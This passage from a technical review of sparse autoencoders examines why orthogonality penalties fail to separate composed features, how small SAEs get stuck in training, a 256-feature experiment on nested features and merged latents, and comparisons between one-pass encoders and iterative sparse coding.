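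Another commenter tried the idea on a one-layer language model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. Their variant of the penalty summed the average similarity, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, and the largest similarity. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 rose from about 17 to about 18. Till had argued that reconstruction should get substantially worse if true features are far from orthogonal, so the small drop is mildly encouraging. But the commenter did not report whether the penalty had made the latents less composite, as it was meant to.

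### Why the penalty fails on two colours and two shapes

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues tested two versions of the proposal on data whose true features they knew. The first penalised the average cosine similarity between decoder columns, counting opposite directions as negative. With this penalty, the SAEs found the same pairs as before.

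The algebra shows why. For four columns $d_1,\dots,d_4$ of length 1,

$$\sum_{i<j}\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{\|d_1+d_2+d_3+d_4\|^2-4}{2}$$

This is lowest, at −2, whenever the four columns add up to zero. They do when the colours and shapes lie along the axes, and also when the pairs lie along the diagonals. Any two pairs of opposite columns reach the minimum, so this version doesn't require the two lines to be at right angles or any other particular angle.

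The second version used absolute values, as Till had suggested. Some SAEs again found the pairs, and in others two latents collapsed onto the same direction. With absolute values, a similarity of −1 adds as much to the penalty as a similarity of 1. The correct dictionary has two pairs of opposite columns and a total of 2. A dictionary with two identical columns can also have a total of 2, although it leaves part of the plane without a latent.

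Once two columns coincide, the penalty also keeps them together. A collapsed column has similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three, which sum to 1. To reach the empty direction, it has to turn 180 degrees, and after 45 degrees the absolute values of its similarities sum to 2.12. Gradient descent would have to pass through this higher penalty, and the gain in reconstruction was evidently too small to overcome it.

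Neither version could have favored the axes over the diagonals, and the same is true of any penalty that depends only on the decoder columns and treats all directions alike. Anders and colleagues stressed that the idea might still work in other models.

### Later orthogonality penalties

*OrtSAE* made the idea practical for large SAEs. At each training step, it splits the latents at random into groups of about 8,192 to avoid comparing every latent with every other one. It then finds each latent's highest signed cosine similarity within its group, squares it, and averages the results. Opposite columns therefore incur no penalty, while two identical columns incur the maximum. The penalty should push collapsed latents apart, but in the plane it is 0 for both the axes and the diagonals.

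*OrtSAE* uses "red square" to explain the problem, but its experiments are on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which have no list of true features to compare the latents with. It measures composition by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder columns and checking how much of their variance it explains. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this share was 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, 0.34 for the SAE trained with OrtSAE's penalty and 0.35 for a Matryoshka SAE. The penalty lowered the explained variance of the activations only from 0.843 to 0.836.

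This measure isn't independent of the penalty, which made the columns about as similar to one another as random directions are. A small second SAE has trouble compressing such columns, whether or not each one represents a single feature. The drop in absorption is stronger evidence because absorption is measured by when latents fire. On the same layer, the absorption rate fell from 0.22 to 0.095, though the Matryoshka SAE had a lower rate of 0.015.

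Two later methods vary the penalty. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds up the squared similarities of all pairs of columns, so it again penalises opposite directions. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a small second SAE alongside the first and penalises latents whose columns the second SAE can rebuild from a few shared pieces. This test is closer to the definition of a conjunction than similarity is, since two true features may be similar without either being a sum of others.

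Coloured shapes would be a fairer test of such penalties if each feature had its own dimension. "Red triangle" and "red circle" would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and Till's sum would be 2 for the four pairs and 0 for the four parts. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 and amplitudes of 1, the parts have the lower loss if the weight on this sum is above 0.028. With a cap of two active latents instead, both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly when colour and shape are equally strong, so any positive weight would favour the parts.

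## Whether training reaches the predicted solution

Comparing losses shows which dictionary is best for the objective, but training may not find it. Till noticed this in the experiment with two colours and two shapes. When colour and shape are equally strong, four latents along the diagonals give the lowest loss for any λ, but few of the trained SAEs came close to that dictionary. He suspected that SAEs with so few dimensions and parameters get stuck in local minima, which are solutions that any small change makes worse. One of the experimenters replied that early runs with more features and wider dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often.

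### How a small SAE can get stuck

We can check part of Till's explanation by treating the four latents as a rigid cross that training can only rotate. If the amplitudes are equal, the average L1 norm falls steadily as the cross rotates towards the diagonals, whatever its starting angle, so nothing in this simplified picture would stop the SAE from reaching them.

With independent amplitudes, let $p$ be the share of inputs that contain a single feature, and let φ be the angle between the cross and the axes, from 0 to 45 degrees. The average L1 norm is

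$$C(\varphi)=\frac p2(\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi)+(1-p)\left(\cos\varphi+\frac{\sin^2\varphi}{3\cos\varphi}\right)$$

At $p=0$, this falls all the way to the diagonals. At $p=0.5$, a cross that starts within about 6 degrees of the diagonals turns towards them, and any other cross turns towards the axes. Above $p\approx0.57$, every starting angle leads to the axes. So a rigid cross could get stuck on the pairs when half the inputs have a single feature, but not when three-quarters do. Many SAEs also missed the separate features when three-quarters of the inputs had a single feature, so something this picture leaves out must have stopped them.

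Training may lose a latent. Three directions spread around a plane are enough to reconstruct every point in it, so the fourth latent can stop firing or duplicate another without harming the reconstruction. The remaining three latents then can't match all four features.

Tang and colleagues give an example of how a latent can become permanently inactive. Two orthogonal features never fire together, and the SAE has two latents but lets only the stronger one fire on each input. Latent 1 fires with activation 1 on either feature and contributes (0.5, 0.5) to the reconstruction, while latent 2 never fires. The squared errors on the two features sum to 1, although a correct dictionary would have no error. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone don't reduce the error, and latent 2 receives no gradient because it is never active.

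In this example, latent 1 points halfway between two features that never occur together. A decoder column that looks like a conjunction can therefore come from failed training, even if the objective does not reward combining the features. Giving inactive latents new weights during training, as Bricken and colleagues did, can correct this failure.

Training reaches the predicted solution in some small problems, including the four-feature absorption experiment. *HiPACE* predicts the number of active latents at which an SAE switches from separate latents for the children to one latent for their parent. In 12 of 16 settings, trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of that number. The four exceptions all had 16 children per family, and in those settings the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for what individual children add.

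### An experiment with 256 features

In September 2026, Plascencia tested the predictions on a larger problem, following an experiment that Levine had specified in advance in a research agenda. The data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs, each with a potential parent and a potential child. A nesting fraction γ sets how many pairs are nested.

Each feature is drawn independently with probability 1/32 on each input. An ordinary feature fires whenever it is drawn, but a nested child fires only when both it and its parent are drawn, which happens on one input in 1,024. Active features have amplitudes between 1 and 2.

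The SAEs are the plain kind, with ReLU latents, an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length 1, but no decoder bias. Their loss is

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|f\|_1$$

The full grid has eleven values of γ from 0 to 1, five values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, and widths of 128, 256 and 512. With 20 random starts for each of the 165 settings, that makes 3,300 SAEs. Plascencia classified the results with three definitions, which count only latents that fire at least once as merged or split:

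| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recovery | each of the 256 features has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 |
| Merge | a latent lies within a distance of 0.05 of $\alpha v_i+\beta v_k$, with α and β at least 0.1, and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 with either feature |
| Split | at least two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the same feature |

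The specification requires every training step to use all 262,144 samples. At a width of 256, this took about ten hours for each setting, so Plascencia ran only ten settings this way, training 200 SAEs in total. None of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merged latent.

| γ | λ | Width | Median best cosine | Features at 0.90 or above | Share of latents active (compared with true share) |
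|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.580 | 0 | 0.479 (15×) |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.479 (17×) |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0.312 (13×) |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 0.294 (12×) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 0.303 (13×) |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 0.450 (19×) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0 | 0.476 (20×) |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.538 | 0.1 | 0.467 (24×) |
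| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.473 | 0.2 | 0.450 (28×) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 0.234 (10×) |

The reconstructions were nearly perfect, with an error of at most about 0.1% of an input's squared length. But most latents pointed well away from the features, and far too many fired at once. Without nesting, an input contains eight features on average, but about 123 latents were active. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

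The SAEs had learned something about the features, since 256 random directions would give a median best cosine of only about 0.34. Some features were also recovered better than the medians suggest, and in 44 of the 200 SAEs at least one feature had its own latent at the 0.95 cutoff. Across all runs there were 215 such matches, out of a possible 51,200.

At γ = 0.5, alignment was best at λ = 0.003 and got worse at 0.01. Doubling the width at λ = 0.001 raised the median cosine from 0.572 to 0.712 and the number of matched features from less than one per SAE to about nine. Little of this is due to chance, because doubling the number of random directions would raise their median cosine only to about 0.37. Of these ten settings, only the one with wider SAEs produced split features, in 5 of 20 runs.

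Doubling the number of training steps at the best λ raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Switching to small random batches, the usual way to train an SAE, gave 0.739 and was about 64 times faster. Plascencia then trained all 3,300 SAEs with small batches and again found no recovery and no merge. A third of them had only 128 latents, so they couldn't have recovered 256 features. In the best setting, 4.6% of features had a matching latent.

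### How much the missing merges show

The merge test is much stricter about direction than the recovery test. The recovery threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.95, allows a latent to be up to 18 degrees from its feature, but a merged latent must lie within 3 degrees of the plane containing its two features. Since most latents in these SAEs were far from any feature, the merge test could easily have missed approximate merges. The result rules out clean conjunction latents, but not a general tendency to mix parents with their children.

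Nesting seemed to have almost no effect. In the small-batch grid, the best share of matched features was 4.6% without nesting and 4.5% with every pair nested. But raising γ also changes how often features fire. A nested child fires 32 times less often than an ordinary feature, which should make it harder to learn. The average number of active features also falls from 8 to about 4, which should make the rest easier to learn. Because these effects could mask each other, Plascencia proposes a control in which equally rare features fire independently. In the 200 slower runs, the comparison across γ also used λ = 0.01, where almost no feature was well aligned even without nesting.

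The penalties were also weak. Because this loss halves the squared error, a latent that reconstructs its target alone falls short by λ, which is at most 1% of the amplitude in this grid. In the colour-and-shape experiment, whose loss was scaled differently, λ from 0.01 to 1 gives a shortfall of 0.5% to 50% for a single feature of amplitude 1. Plascencia's strongest penalty is therefore close to the weakest one in that experiment.

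A weak penalty alone doesn't explain the missing merges. At λ = 0.01, merging one nested pair would lower Plascencia's loss by at most about 0.000008, because the pair rarely occurs together. In the four-feature experiment, full absorption lowered the loss by only about a tenth as much, and training still reached it. The features in that experiment were at right angles, but with 256 features in 64 dimensions, each latent also picks up interference from other active features. This interference probably matters more than how much merging lowers the loss.

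The results also cover only one random set of feature directions and one type of SAE. The plain L1 version had no method for reviving inactive latents, and Plascencia lists other SAE types among the next things to test.

### Other types of SAE on independent features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides some evidence about other types of SAE, although all its features fire independently. Its SAEs had the right width for the 3,200 features and the right L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200. The team attributes the difference to TopK's fixed limit on the number of active latents for each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

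In the more realistic version, the most common features fire on one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. TopK autoencoders recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the difference in recovery was not visible in reconstruction quality.

These percentages weight very rare and common features equally. The recovered features were mostly the most common ones. If they were exactly the most common ones, TopK's 43% would account for about 99% of all feature occurrences, and the other types' 7% to 9% would account for about 50% to 60%. TopK's result is therefore better than it first appears, but the other types missed many fairly common features.

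The same team also ran the large benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which includes correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine similarity was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. In the benchmark's original tests, though, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents. The two comparisons use different measures and probably different training settings, so neither gives a reliable ranking.

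### Whether codes for two features combine

Another way to test for conjunctions is to check which latents fire. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, presented an SAE with feature $i$ alone, feature $j$ alone, and both together. If each feature has its own latent, the latents active on the combined input should be the union of those active on each feature alone. Recall is the share of this union that stays active on the combined input. Precision is the share of the latents active on the combined input that belong to the union.

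Four dictionaries show what the scores can detect:

| Dictionary | What fires on the combined input | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | both latents | 1 | 1 |
| Till's {1, 2, 1+2} | only the conjunction latent | 0 | 0 |
| Colour–shape pairs in a plane | "red triangle", but not "red circle" or "blue triangle" | 0.33 | 1 |
| Axes of the space and their opposites, unrelated to the features | one latent per axis | about 0.67 | 1 |

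Bolik and colleagues trained plain L1 SAEs on 10, 50 or 100 independent, nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, with each feature firing on 20% of inputs. Recall and precision were mostly between 0.8 and 1. With ten features, narrow SAEs had lower recall while precision stayed near 1, so some latents stopped firing when the features appeared together. The researchers suggest that hedging may be the cause.

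Scores this high mean that most pairs of features did not have a conjunction latent that replaced their separate latents. The average could still be this high if a few pairs did. In the earlier experiment with eight latents for four features, one of the six pairs had a conjunction latent, and the average score would have been about 0.83 if the other five pairs had each scored 1.

The scores are also weak evidence of whether each feature has its own latent, since even the dictionary of axes reaches 0.67 and 1. In a larger test with 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, Bolik and colleagues found that some SAEs with fewer latents than features scored high. They caution that a very narrow SAE can score well because many inputs activate the same few latents.

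### One pass or many steps

The loss comparisons in earlier sections often assume that each input gets its best possible activations. Finding these activations for a fixed dictionary is called sparse coding. An SAE's encoder must instead compute them in a single pass, with the same weights for every input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as a fast approximation to sparse coding, whose encoder may not return the exact solution.

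Suppose two latents have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the input contains only feature 1, at amplitude 1. Their dot products with the input are 1 and 0.5, so an encoder that used these directly would wrongly activate latent 2. An iterative method repeatedly compares the reconstruction with the input and corrects the activations. With a negligible penalty and a suitable step size, latent 1's activation rises through 0.67, 0.78 and 0.85 towards 1, while latent 2's falls through 0.33, 0.22 and 0.15 towards 0.

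A one-pass encoder with better weights could also solve this small case, but when there are more features than dimensions, no fixed weights can remove all the interference. In Plascencia's data without nesting, the dot product of the input with an inactive feature has a typical size of about 0.54, and the lowest amplitude of an active feature is 1. If latents fired whenever the dot product exceeded 1, about eight would fire by mistake on an average input, which is as many as the features actually present. Better encoder weights would reduce these mistakes but not eliminate them.

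The trained SAEs clearly did not find the best activations. In 64 dimensions, an exact solution generally needs at most 64 active latents, but the SAEs used between 75 and 123 on average. (This count includes even extremely small activations.)

An SAE may even reach a lower loss without learning the true features. A dictionary of the 64 axes and their opposites lets an ordinary encoder reconstruct every input exactly. On the data without nesting, its activations would have an average L1 norm of about 27, compared with 12 for the true features. At λ = 0.01, using the true features would therefore reduce the L1 penalty by about 0.15 per input. But leaving out one feature of amplitude 1.5 adds about 1.1 to the loss, so an encoder that missed one feature in every seven or eight inputs would cancel that reduction. The diffuse solutions could be close to the best that a one-pass encoder can do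 at these penalties.

So the experiment doesn't prove that training missed the minimum of its own loss. Plascencia makes the same point, noting that the prediction of merged latents comes from a case with two features and exact coding. The difference could come from the encoder, the larger number of features, the limited sample or the path that training took.

### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

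In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features. In most of their tests, up to ten features were active at once. They found the activations with an iterative algorithm called FISTA and scored how closely these followed the true amplitudes, with 1 being a perfect score.

With the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on the kinds of combinations seen in training, at every size they tested. Recovery became nearly perfect once the number of dimensions reached about

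$$2k\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

for $m$ features with $k$ active at once. For Plascencia's data without nesting, this gives about 55 dimensions, fewer than the 64 available. Exact coding with the true dictionary should therefore work on a typical input, though not on those with unusually many active features.

By the same rule, the data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* would need about 200 dimensions for an SAE to get the activations exactly right, but they have only 100. TopK still recovered nearly all the directions in the simpler version, so an SAE can apparently learn the right directions even when it can't produce exact activations.

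Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This hardly improved the scores, which stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most SAEs. They also trained dictionaries from scratch by alternating between FISTA and updates to the dictionary. These scored about 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems but only about 0.3 with 10,000 features. TopK was again an exception among the SAEs, with a score of about 0.87 on 100 features. The team concluded that the main problem is the learned dictionary, not the encoder.

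Barin-Pacela and colleagues are right that a better encoder can't make up for a bad dictionary after training. But the encoder may be why the dictionary is bad, because the SAE learns its decoder columns from the activations the encoder produces. Training with FISTA used much better activations. When the team started FISTA training from a TopK SAE's dictionary, the dictionary's score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. The SAE's solution was evidently close to a better one that its own training had not reached.

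The comparison also used a much weaker penalty for the SAEs, which trained with a coefficient of 0.0001, than for FISTA, which used 0.1. The team checked that changing FISTA's coefficient made little difference to the SAE dictionaries, but this doesn't show what the SAEs would have learned under a stronger penalty. With 100 features, the ReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, so their penalty was probably too weak to produce a sparse code.

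A larger encoder may not solve the problem either. In a small example with three features in two dimensions, the training data contained features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. With an extra encoder layer, the SAE recovered the amplitudes almost perfectly for those pairs, but when features 1 and 3 appeared together, it still represented them as one of the training pairs. The encoder had learned which features usually occur together. Sparse coding, which treats each input separately, recovered all three features.

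These experiments contain no nested features, so they don't show whether exact coding would prevent conjunctions. For nested pairs, exact coding could make conjunctions more common, because an SAE with better activations would be more likely to reach the two-feature optimum, which includes a merged latent.
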